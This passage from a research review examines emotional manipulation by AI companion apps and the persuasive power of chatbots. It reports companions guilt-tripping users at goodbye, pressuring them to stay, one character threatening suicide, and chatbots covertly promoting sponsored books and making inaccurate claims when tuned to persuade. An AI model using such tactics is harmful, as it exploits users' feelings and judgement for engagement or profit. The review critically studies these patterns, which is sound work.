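Every conversation was also a first meeting, so the study shows that the apps can produce such replies without a long relationship, but not how they treat somebody who has talked to the same companion for a year. Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time. Because it was the only such app in the study, the results can't show whether its purpose, its business model or something in its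 software made the difference.

### Why people stayed

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers ran three experiments with 3,458 American adults in total. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4. They then had to send a farewell, and Jessie replied with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative messages copied from the apps. They could then leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

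The table shows what they did on average. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 other people read a short exchange in an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
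| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. The most effective was the hint at something worth staying for, in which Jessie said there was one more thing to say before the person left. The paper's headline claim that manipulative farewells raise engagement by up to 14 times comes from this tactic. The number of messages rose by 3.37, more than 14 times the 0.23 that people sent after an ordinary goodbye. In absolute terms, the tactic added about three short messages and 82 seconds.

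Some of those messages were hardly engagement in the usual sense. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% included a polite reply of the kind people write to avoid seeming rude. When Jessie claimed to exist solely for the user, one participant answered, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

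De Freitas and colleagues wanted to know which feelings kept people there, so they asked participants afterwards how curious, angry, guilty or entertained they had felt on reading the reply. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular feeling:

indirect effect = a × b,

where a is the amount by which the reply changed the feeling, and b is how much longer people stayed for each extra point of that feeling.

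Curiosity helped to explain the effect of the "one more thing" reply. Anger helped to explain why all five tactics produced more messages and words, though not more time, which fits people sending a quick complaint and leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. Guilt may require a closer relationship than people can form with Jessie in 15 minutes.

The second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the "one more thing" reply with an ordinary goodbye after either five or fifteen minutes of chat. The reply worked equally well after both. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. This is the paper's best evidence that people were not staying because they enjoyed the chat.

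Curiosity seems to explain only part of the effect, however. In the longer chats, the reply raised curiosity by about 15 points, and each point went with about 0.4 extra seconds, or roughly six seconds in total. If the total gain was anything like the 82 seconds in the first experiment, the curiosity that people reported accounts for less than a tenth of it. Perhaps the questionnaire measured curiosity badly. People may also have stayed longer because they had to type a reply and wait for the answer to hear the one more thing, even if they were only mildly interested. The researchers assigned the replies at random but not the feelings, so b, the link between curiosity and extra time, is a correlation, and some other difference between people could explain it.

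The cruder tactics may drive customers away. Restraint raised people's intention to quit the app by 28 points, emotional neglect by 24, and pressure to respond by about 15. People were also more willing to warn others about the app. After the first experiment, participants complained on Reddit that the chatbot, Jessie, had turned clingy, and one compared it to an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide. Suggesting that users were leaving too soon, or had something to stay for, did not noticeably raise their intention to quit.

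De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting "one more thing" manipulation, and that the tactics nobody notices may be the most harmful. His own data support a slightly different account. Participants rated that reply as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye but didn't hold it against the app, which leaves a company with little reason to remove it. Still, people who read two lines about an invented app may not predict well how they would react to a companion they had grown fond of. They might forgive much more, or they might tire of a companion that keeps trying to stop them from leaving.

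### After months instead of minutes

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, September 2026) addressed what these experiments could not cover by interviewing sixteen young adults from seven countries who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, most for at least three months. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats.

Companions often pressured users to stay throughout the relationship, not only at goodbyes. After one woman said good morning, her companion asked her over and over whether she really loved him. When a man complained that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that she had begun to wonder whether he would stop talking to her once his life improved. He dropped the subject and asked what was worrying her. People in the study said they felt obliged to look after their companions, much as Replika users did in the forum posts that Laestadius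 and colleagues analysed.

In the worst case, a woman dated a Character.AI character that another user had based on a mentally ill man in a novel she didn't know. The character insulted her, told her to change out of a dress before a party, and threatened to kill himself when she tried to break up with him. She knew he wasn't real, but the experience frightened her enough to put her off AI relationships.

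Another participant described how the drama led her to spend money. Her companion would block her when they quarrelled, and she had to win him back. "When you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast", she said, and after that she had to pay for more messages. A quarrel could therefore work much like the puzzle game's slow refill of lives, with the app causing a frustration and then selling a way out of it. Her story doesn't show that the company planned this. A model that imitates lovers will also imitate their quarrels, and a daily message limit will make any long conversation expensive, whether or not the couple is quarrelling.

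Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships. They conclude that companions "are designed to hold onto their users", but their evidence is what the companions wrote, not how anyone designed them. Five of the sixteen people had fallen for general-purpose assistants: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek. The man whose companion wrote that she feared he would stop talking to her was using ChatGPT. It seems more likely that the model was playing the role he had given it than that OpenAI designed it to act like a needy girlfriend.

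The sample was small and may overrepresent dramatic stories, because the researchers found some participants through their public posts about AI relationships. Participants also chose which chats to share. Several valued the behaviour that the paper criticises. An autistic man was glad that his companion claimed to be autistic and to have had similar family trouble, and he thought the $40 he paid was worth it for his mental health. One woman's companion encouraged her to go out and talk to people, though it added that she would always have it to come back to.

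### Where manipulation begins

Some of these replies are easy to condemn, but others are harder to judge, partly because manipulation is defined by how an influence works and a dark pattern by whom it serves. Four cases show the difference between the two.

In a fantasy game, a wounded scout might beg the player not to leave her in the forest. Her plea is meant to stir the player's feelings, and it gives no reason that applies outside the story. On one view, though, it is no more manipulative than a sad film, because people play such games to be moved. The player is deciding what the hero should do, and can save the game and stop without answering her.

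The same plea becomes objectionable if she makes it because the player has opened the menu to quit. It then concerns the player's decision to stop playing rather than the hero's decision in the story, and the studio is using the player's sympathy to extend a session. Children may not notice the difference. The distinction is fairly clear in a scripted game, since the studio decides what triggers the line. It is less clear in a companion app, where the story and the chat share one window. Some of the arm-grabbing in the farewell study could have been welcome role-play, but the user had said they wanted to log off, and a character can accept that without breaking the story.

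A companion that says "I'll miss you" is harder to judge if the user has asked for affection. Suppose Karol sets his companion, Ada, to be loving, and she says this each night when he goes to bed. He knows Ada is an AI, and the phrase puts no pressure on him. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) distinguishes companions, which aim to bond with a particular user, from tools, which deal with people more as a shopkeeper does. Such words are part of what a companion's users have signed up for, though they would be strange from a banking assistant.

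On the other hand, Ada will not miss him, and the phrase works only to the extent that part of him feels she will. Asking for affection also differs from asking for help staying up late. Joshi and colleagues accept that people may want a chatbot to act out feelings, but suggest that users should have to switch this on.

The words that follow "I'll miss you" probably matter more than the phrase itself. "I'll miss you, sleep well" accepts that he is leaving, while "I'll miss you, do you have to?" asks him to reconsider. Jessie's ordinary goodbye kindly wished people a calm and peaceful day, and most people then left, so a company can offer warmth without using it to delay anyone. But if a company's tests showed that Ada's affection kept people up, and the company chose the wording for that reason, even the gentler version would start to look like a dark pattern.

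Guilt can also serve the user. Suppose Karol wants to give up smoking, and Ada tells him it breaks her heart to see him buy another packet. This isn't a dark pattern, because it serves his own aim and earns the company nothing. Friends and parents often say such things. If it works he may live longer, which seems more important than a principled objection to a little guilt.

It is still manipulation, because he would be giving up cigarettes to spare Ada feelings that do not exist. The fitness coach who shames a client is also manipulating them, however good the exercise is for them. The tactic has practical problems too. He might stop telling Ada when he smokes, or stop using the app, since the claim that leaving would hurt the companion was among the replies that made people most want to quit. And a user who has learned to give in to Ada's professed hurt about cigarettes may give in to it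 about other things.

Ada could better remind him that he promised his brother he would stop. That may make him feel just as guilty, but the promise and the brother are real, so his guilt would reflect his actual situation. If he had asked Ada in advance to nag him and pretend to be upset, the objection would weaken further, because he would be using her like an alarm clock, to hold him to a decision he made with a clear head.

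The last case is a tactic that the user recognises and enjoys. Many people know what a streak is for and like keeping one going. Readers know why a chapter ends on a cliffhanger and buy the next book anyway. If manipulation has to bypass someone's judgement, it is hard to see how a tactic they have considered and approved of could be manipulative. The original complaint against manipulation was that it overrides people's judgement, and banning the tactic for their sake would do the same.

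But knowing about a tactic does not always stop it from working. In the farewell experiments, people rated the "one more thing" reply as manipulative, yet many stayed to hear it, though they did not expect to enjoy the conversation any more than those who got an ordinary goodbye. Kirk and colleagues' trial also suggested that enjoyment can fade while the habit remains. Someone who was happy to start a streak in January may resent it by June and still not want to lose 150 days.

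It would help to know whether people would choose the tactic again. A company could ask its users every few months whether they want to keep their streak, with stopping as easy as continuing and nothing lost either way. Users who enjoy the streak could quickly say yes. The answers would be less reliable if Ada asked the question.

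## Whether personal data and attachment make AI more persuasive

The tactics that keep people chatting don't necessarily change what they think or do afterwards. The argument's fourth premise is that AI is already persuasive, and that personal data and attachment make it more so. Researchers have tested the first claim on tens of thousands of people, but nearly all of them were talking to a chatbot they had never used before. There is much less evidence on the second claim, and some of it suggests otherwise.

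### How far a chatbot can move a stranger

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report the largest experiments so far in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. The experiments involved 76,977 people in the UK and 19 language models, which tried to persuade participants to adopt a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation.

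All the versions tested moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved it by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about 9 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers then varied the models and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive.

| Change to the AI | Extra persuasion, in points |
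|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive draft (open models) | 2.3 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

The reward model was much like the one in Chai's companion app, but it picked from at least twelve drafts the one most likely to change the user's mind, rather than keep them talking. A company that already runs a system like Chai's would need new training data but little new infrastructure. The method made a small open model at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. The gain was smaller for the big companies' own models, at about 0.6 points.

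Most of the changes that made the AI more persuasive also led it to make more factual claims. When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims were probably a by-product, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. But a company that trained a model only to persuade could unintentionally make it less truthful.

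Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI using every effective method at once would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

### Against debaters and canvassers

These effects are hard to judge without knowing how persuasive a skilled person could be in the same chat window. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,088 conversations about ten UK policies, in which participants talked to an AI or to another person. The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues.

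| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was within the margin of error. No human persuader in the first two studies, debaters included, had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

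The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

This matters for companions, which usually write short messages, like a friend texting. If Ada sent Karol 300 words of evidence about a housing policy, he would probably find it odd. If she kept to her normal length, she would lose most of the AI's advantage over people. She might still be about as persuasive as a coached debater, which is still a concern.

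A separate experiment tested whether the AI could also persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

These effects faded. In September 2026, the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the opinion studies, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The charity conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

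A single conversation therefore has a small lasting effect, which should reassure anyone worried about chatbots persuading strangers in one short exchange. It is less reassuring about companions, because Ada could return to a subject every week. Whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect is untested, and people may tire of hearing the same argument from a companion.

### From opinions to actions

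Most of this research measures opinions, but campaigns and advertisers usually want people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 UK adults in which AI asked people to sign real petitions. Signing required a name and an email address on a separate website. The conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

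The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. These figures are imprecise because so few versions were compared, and the first is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. They also compare versions of the AI rather than people, so they do not show whether people whose opinions changed were more likely to sign.

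Other results in the paper make it more likely that the difference between opinions and signatures is real. In the first experiment, the versions of the AI that people said taught them more also changed their opinions more (a correlation of 0.87), but did not get more signatures (−0.15). Giving information about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. It raised signatures by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the AI combine all the others.

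The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A companion may similarly be able to get people to act on views they already hold. If Karol already prefers one party but doesn't plan to vote, Ada would only have to persuade him to vote, not change his political views.

Signing a petition takes a minute, and the researchers paid people to have the conversations. The researchers suggest that the hardest part of AI persuasion outside a paid survey may be getting people to talk to the AI at all. A companion app has already solved that problem with its regular users, even if their bond with it doesn't make what it says more persuasive.

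### What personal data adds

Personalisation made AI only slightly more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' 19-model study, adding 0.43 points to a baseline effect of 8.5, an increase of about 5%. The models received people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions their age, party, ideology and other background details. The researchers tried putting this information in the instructions, training the model on personalised conversations, and using the information to choose between drafts. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

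One explanation is that an argument that works well on one person tends to work well on others too. Suppose a campaign has two arguments. The first moves half the public by nine points and the other half by eight, and the second does the reverse. If everybody hears the same argument, the average shift is 8.5 points. If each person hears the argument that works better on them, the average is nine. Perfect targeting adds only half a point because the two arguments' effects on any one person differ by only one point.

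Imperfect knowledge adds even less. If the campaign picks the better argument for a share q of the public, the average shift is

9q + 8(1 − q) = 8 + q.

Guessing at random makes q equal to 0.5. A puzzle game's measure of impulsiveness that was right 60% of the time, as in the earlier example, would raise the average from 8.5 points to 8.6, even if impulsiveness were exactly what decided which argument worked. (The sizes of the shifts are invented.)

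Earlier studies attributed more of AI's persuasiveness to personalisation, partly because some didn't test a chatbot without it. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites three experiments on political persuasion, run by Lin and colleagues, in which every chatbot personalised its answers. A later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy, but when the team ran a fourth experiment that included a chatbot without personalisation, they found no significant difference. Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy beliefs also lacked this comparison, because every persuasive conversation drew on the participant's stated beliefs.

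Small samples can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose people's final opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points and a study compares 200 people who get personalised messages with 200 who do not. The standard error of the difference is

20 × √(2/200) = 2 points,

so the difference has to be about 3.9 points before it counts as statistically significant. If the true benefit is 0.43 points, a study of this size can only report a significant benefit by overstating it about ninefold. Detecting the true figure reliably would take around 34,000 people in each group.

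Some of the earlier evidence still holds. In one experiment that Yazan and colleagues cite, GPT-4 was more persuasive than people when it had personal information about its opponents, though the information did not help on issues where opponents held strong views.

The large studies also gave the AI only a party preference and a paragraph of reasons, much less than a companion app holds after a year of conversations about a user's debts, quarrels and fears. A persuader who knows that a user owes his brother money could find an argument about student loans that no demographic profile would suggest. Personalisation with such records may work much better, but Kirk and colleagues found that memory barely affected attachment, which is a reason not to assume that more history always helps.

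Personal data can also help a persuader choose whom to approach and when, without making any argument stronger. The petition experiments suggest that it helps to know who already agrees but has not acted. An advertiser gains from knowing that somebody needs a new coat this week, even if everyone sees the same advertisement. The experiments on personalised arguments do not measure these uses.

### Warmth from a chatbot people have just met

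People should be easier to persuade when they like and trust the persuader, and research on persuasion between people supports this. Experiments with chatbots have given the idea less support. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people in the UK to imagine a city planning a flood barrier. In this scenario, experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and a chatbot then argued that they had exaggerated those risks. All the chatbots used the same arguments, but some praised the person's questions and added emojis, some explained the arguments through the person's job or hobbies, some did both, and some did neither.

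The plain chatbot did the most to lower people's confidence in the experts. Adding either warmth or personal references alone made it less persuasive by about seven points out of 100. A chatbot with both was 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, a difference within the margin of error. The combination may have seemed more natural than either alone, since talking about someone's hobbies in a cold tone is a little strange.

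People's decisions, however, did not clearly differ between the four chatbots. Of those who had first approved the experts' budget, 54% to 60% turned against it after the chat, depending on the chatbot. Neither warmth nor personal references detectably changed how much people trusted the chatbot, so the experiment does not support the idea that these cues persuade by building trust.

The two seven-point losses are fragile. They equal about 0.15 standard deviations, but the experiment was only large enough to detect effects of 0.20 or more with 80% reliability. They also became unclear once the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers. The safest conclusion is that friendliness did not help. Praise and emojis from an unfamiliar chatbot are also very different from attachment, and someone deciding on a flood budget may reasonably prefer a dry adviser.

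*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's personality affects charitable giving, where feelings should matter more. The study gave each of 360 people one of eight fundraising chatbots, which combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude with different degrees of authority and emotion. The combined personality had no clear effect on donations. People who trusted their chatbot more tended to give more, but the pessimistic chatbots tended to raise more money even though people trusted them less.

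Those last two findings can both be true. Generous people may already be more trusting, in which case a chatbot that earned more trust would not necessarily raise more money. The chatbot might instead be raising money by making people feel sad. Any study that only measures how much people trust or like a chatbot, and then checks whom it persuaded, can't establish whether the trust or liking caused the persuasion.

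In the comparison with experts, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found these attempts to build rapport no more persuasive than the fact-based conversations. But all the participants were strangers, and the researchers note that messages between friends can be unusually effective.

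There is also slight evidence that rapport makes AI more persuasive. In Sasaki's *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), an AI tried to persuade a participant and a second AI in the same chat. Participants' opinions changed most when the session began with an icebreaker and the second AI then adopted the persuader's view. They changed less when the second AI continued to disagree. Most of the effect looks like conformity, though the icebreaker seems to have added to it.

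### A bond formed in fifteen minutes

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) is the study that comes closest to testing a bond. In it, 120 people chatted with Drew, a sociable chatbot that talked about its favourite food and asked about theirs. Drew also told them something false, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the same 15-minute session, a third of the participants received a correction from Drew, a third from a web page, and a third from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

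Among the people Drew corrected, those who felt more comfortable confiding in it changed their belief more. The other two groups showed no such pattern. Sen and Lee conclude that a social connection makes a correction more effective, provided the correction comes from the chatbot the person feels connected to. If that is right, the same would presumably hold for false claims.

The result rests on very few people. Sen and Lee used four ratings of the conversation, including self-disclosure, to predict how much each person's belief changed. They report that these explained 82.5% of the variation (R² = 0.825), with an F statistic of 34.22. For a standard regression with k predictors and n people,

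F = (R² ÷ k) ÷ ((1 − R²) ÷ (n − k − 1)).

With k = 4, this gives n − k − 1 = 29, so n = 34. That fits the rest of the paper, where the main comparisons include 102 people in three groups.

An R² of 0.825 is also suspiciously high. Self-disclosure alone had a correlation of 0.38 with belief change, which accounts for only about 15% of the variation. Sen and Lee's significance levels for the group's correlations fit 33 people slightly better than 34. With 33, the reported F is correct only if the regression had no constant term. Leaving out that term inflates R², because the regression is then compared with a prediction of no change instead of the average change. Predicting the group's average change for everyone would then give an R² of about 0.75. The published figures do not prove that the constant term was left out, but they are a good reason to ignore the 82.5%.

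That problem doesn't affect the correlation with self-disclosure, but nobody was randomly assigned to feel close to Drew, and people who open up to a chatbot may simply be more willing to accept what it tells them. The group averages are more informative. Belief in the false claim fell by 2.8 points on a seven-point scale when Drew corrected it, 3.0 when Dr. Kerry did and 2.6 when the web page did. These differences were not significant, so even if liking Drew made it more persuasive, Drew was not significantly better than a web page at changing people's minds.

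People did rate Drew as more trustworthy and more expert when it corrected itself than when someone else corrected it. This could matter more than winning one argument, because a companion that admits its mistakes might keep its user's confidence.

### A record of being right

Trust can also come from experience. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave students reasoning questions and then let them discuss five with an AI adviser. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

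In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. An adviser that had been right four times persuaded 95% of them on the fifth question, while one that had been wrong four times still persuaded 61%. For this last test, the researchers chose questions that students were unsure about, so about 40% might have switched by chance.

When students did not learn the correct answers, the adviser's record made no reliable difference to how often it persuaded them. An adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. Users seem to trust an AI considerably from the start and lose that trust only when something outside the conversation exposes its mistakes. In an experiment with feedback, people accepted advice from AI 83% of the time and from other people 65% of the time.

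Users get no such feedback on most of what they discuss with a companion. Karol can check whether Ada was right about tomorrow's weather, but he will never learn whether he would have been happier had he ignored her advice and left his course. A year of pleasant conversations may therefore give him less reason to trust Ada than it seems, and less chance to discover that her advice is bad. However, the experiment consisted of only five short chats about physics and logic, and none of the participants had any affection for the adviser.

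Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with advisers' success. This is only a correlation, because the advisers chose their own tactics, but companion apps already tend to flatter their users.

### Selling things to strangers

A companion's first commercial use of persuasion would probably be product recommendations, like the paid restaurant suggestion Burtell and Woodside imagined. The best evidence again comes from people with no existing relationship with the chatbot. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to promote as sponsored.

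| How participants found a book | Share who chose a sponsored one |
|---|---|
| Search engine that put sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| The same, with instructions to hide what it was doing | 40.7% |

Listing the sponsored books first hardly mattered, so the persuasion came from what the chatbot said about them. Warning people about the persuasion barely helped, and fewer than one in four people who talked to an unlabelled persuasive chatbot noticed any bias. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so the chatbot was not steering people to better ones.

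People had little at stake, though. Most took a dollar when offered it instead of the book. They might resist persuasion more if they were choosing a phone contract. Those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were as likely to keep their book as those who had used the search engine. Only about 5% of participants changed their minds when they learned about the sponsorship.

A company could influence choices like these without an affectionate companion. An affectionate one might be even more persuasive, or users might react badly if they learned that a companion they saw as a friend had been paid to recommend something. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

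### The test nobody has run

Several studies have some of the features needed to test whether personal data and attachment make AI more persuasive. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults debated climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths with an AI model once a week for four weeks, each keeping the same model throughout. After each debate they reported how far their opinion had moved. The study provides rare data on repeated persuasion, but it did not vary how the models related to people. Most of the 2,644 people who registered also dropped out, and those who stayed probably enjoyed arguing with an AI more than most people do.

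Research on companions tends to have the opposite gap. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial that assigned people to use Replika or play word games for three weeks, then measured the effects on their social lives. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) reports on a study that followed people who already had AI companions as they got to know a new chatbot over a month. By the third week, they responded to the new chatbot more like they did to their own companions, but the study measured attachment and dependence, not persuasion.

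Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial of warm and distant models comes closer to testing whether attachment makes AI more persuasive. Warmth shifted some beliefs about AI consciousness. It also slightly raised reliance, a measure that included whether people acted on the AI's advice, though participants did not find the warm models more helpful. But relying more on an assistant is different from being persuaded when it argues for something.

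Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which an AI companion tries to change the mind of a long-term user or sell them something. The claim that attachment makes AI more persuasive therefore rests mainly on analogy with human relationships. The analogy is reasonable, but it was also reasonable to expect personalised arguments to be far more effective than ordinary ones, and they have not proved to be.

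A trial could settle much of this by combining methods that researchers have already used:

1. Assign people at random to a warm or a distant model, and have them talk to it several times a week for at least a month.
2. Measure their attachment, then have the model argue for a position with half of each group and talk about something neutral with the other half.
3. Give both models the same arguments and keep their messages to the same length, so that a warm model does not lose simply by making fewer factual claims.
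4. Record opinions and a real choice, such as which charity receives a donation or which book someone takes home.
5. Ask again several months later.

The extra persuasion that comes from the relationship would then be

(warm and persuaded − warm and neutral) − (distant and persuaded − distant and neutral),

where each term is a group's average final opinion. The neutral groups matter because a month with a warm model might change opinions by itself, whether or not it argues for anything.

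Such a trial would have to be large. If final opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 2,000 people in four equal groups would give an 80% chance of detecting an extra five points. Roughly that many signed up for Kirk and colleagues' main trial. Detecting an extra two points would take about 12,500 people, so a null result from a smaller trial would not rule out a modest effect.

A month may also be too short to produce the devotion that some Replika users describe. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to love a companion for a year, but they could recruit users who already love theirs and randomly assign which chatbot gives them a recommendation. One group would receive it from their own companion, another from an unfamiliar chatbot with access to their chat history, and a third from an unfamiliar chatbot with no information about them. Comparing the first two groups would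 show the effect of the bond, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the data. A companion company would have to cooperate, and users would have to agree beforehand to an experiment on influence without knowing when it would happen.

The follow-up could also test Barnes's idea that persuaders lack time. After the first attempt, half the users would hear the argument again every week and the other half would never hear it again. If the effect lasted only in the first group, a companion's main advantage would be the chance to repeat the argument, and its influence would gradually fade once a user stopped opening the app.

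## Persuasion through play and AI game characters

In nearly all of those experiments, a chatbot argued for a position in a chat window. A game can persuade without anyone making an argument, because its designers choose what players do and what happens as a result. Some games now have AI game characters, whose speech comes from a language model instead of a script. There is reasonable evidence that games can shift attitudes a little, but hardly any evidence about what these characters add to that effect.

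### Four ways a game can persuade

In 2007 the game scholar Ian Bogost popularised the term "procedural rhetoric" for persuasion through a game's rules, including what they reward and punish. America's Army, a free shooting game that the US Army released in 2002 to attract recruits, persuades in this way. *War Games at Work* (Allen, 2012) describes a round from the viewpoint of a player's soldier, PJ, who has wounded an enemy. Killing the man now would break the rules of engagement and could land PJ in the game's version of Fort Leavenworth, a military prison, so PJ ties him up instead. Because players learn that they must follow the laws of war to keep playing, the game can convey that American soldiers follow those laws without saying so.

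Games can also persuade by giving players a role. In A Breathtaking Journey, a virtual-reality game developed with Amnesty International, the player travels to Europe as a refugee. *Persuasive Gaming in Context* (de la Hera, Jansz and colleagues, 2021) explains that the designers wanted to arouse empathy. Unlike someone reading about a refugee's choices in a news report, the player has to act from inside the refugee's situation.

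People absorbed in a story are too caught up in events to weigh each claim they hear. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a text game in which the player is Alex, who has six days to win over a smoggy city before a vote on transport. The player comes across facts about buses while thinking about the vote.

Repeated practice can make an action familiar or even automatic. Games involve more repetition than leaflets, which people seldom read twice. America's Army players fight over the same street many times, treating teammates' wounds as the game's first-aid training taught them.

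Bogost expected games to become a major tool of persuasion but has since acknowledged that not everything turned out that way. Another game scholar, Miguel Sicart, objected in 2011 that players make their own decisions, so a designer cannot determine what they take from the rules. Allen's account supports Sicart's objection. Rules can control what people do in a game without changing what they believe outside it, as when PJ bandages his team leader because he thinks that a wounded man can still draw enemy fire and that he himself might get a medal. He does what the Army would want, but for reasons that have little to do with its values.

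### How much games change attitudes

Kolek, Ropovik and colleagues (2023), in *Video Games and Attitude Change*, combined 119 results on whether narrative games change players' attitudes to the topics they depict. They measured the effect with Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = difference between two average attitudes ÷ standard deviation.

For explicit attitudes, which people state themselves, g was 0.24. If the comparison group did not play, this means the average player's attitude would be more in line with the game's message than those of about 59% of non-players, compared with 50% if the game had no effect. For implicit attitudes, which researchers infer from automatic associations, g was 0.36, based on only 18 results.

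On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20, as in the earlier examples, an effect size of 0.24 is about five points. Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots moved opinion by 9.4 points. The topics and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but these results give no reason to think that games are unusually persuasive.

Kolek and colleagues judged half of the studies to be at high risk of bias, so the true effect could well be smaller. They found little sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. Implicit attitudes changed more in studies with longer play, which would matter for games that people play for years, though those studies may have differed in other ways.

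One controlled study suggests that a game's effect can last. According to the abstract in University XP's *Can Video Games Change Attitudes Towards History*, the study tested Czechoslovakia 38–89: Borderlands, a game about the expulsion of the Sudeten Germans after the Second World War. Compared with a control group, players became more critical of the expulsion, by 0.34 standard deviations on general questions and 0.53 on specific ones. At a later follow-up, the effect on specific questions was still 0.44, but the effect on general questions had shrunk to 0.16 and was no longer significant. The game did not change implicit attitudes, although the meta-analysis found its larger average effect on those.

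### Did America's Army recruit anyone?

America's Army is the best-known attempt by a government to persuade through a game. According to Allen, its main purpose was to get the Army more and better recruits. The Army also used it to bring young people and recruiters together. CBS News' *Army Recruits Video Gamers* describes a New York tournament where recruiters waited at the door and an officer hoped to sign up five to ten people.

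The most impressive claim about the game is that it made 30% of Americans aged 16 to 24 think better of the Army. Cowan (2009) repeats this from the Washington Examiner, which attributed it to a 2008 study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But wgrover's *On Training, Recruitment Uses For Army Games* quotes a 2004 New York Times Magazine article that had already given a figure of 30% for a much narrower group. In that article, 30% of a group of young people with a favourable view of the military said they had got that view from the game.

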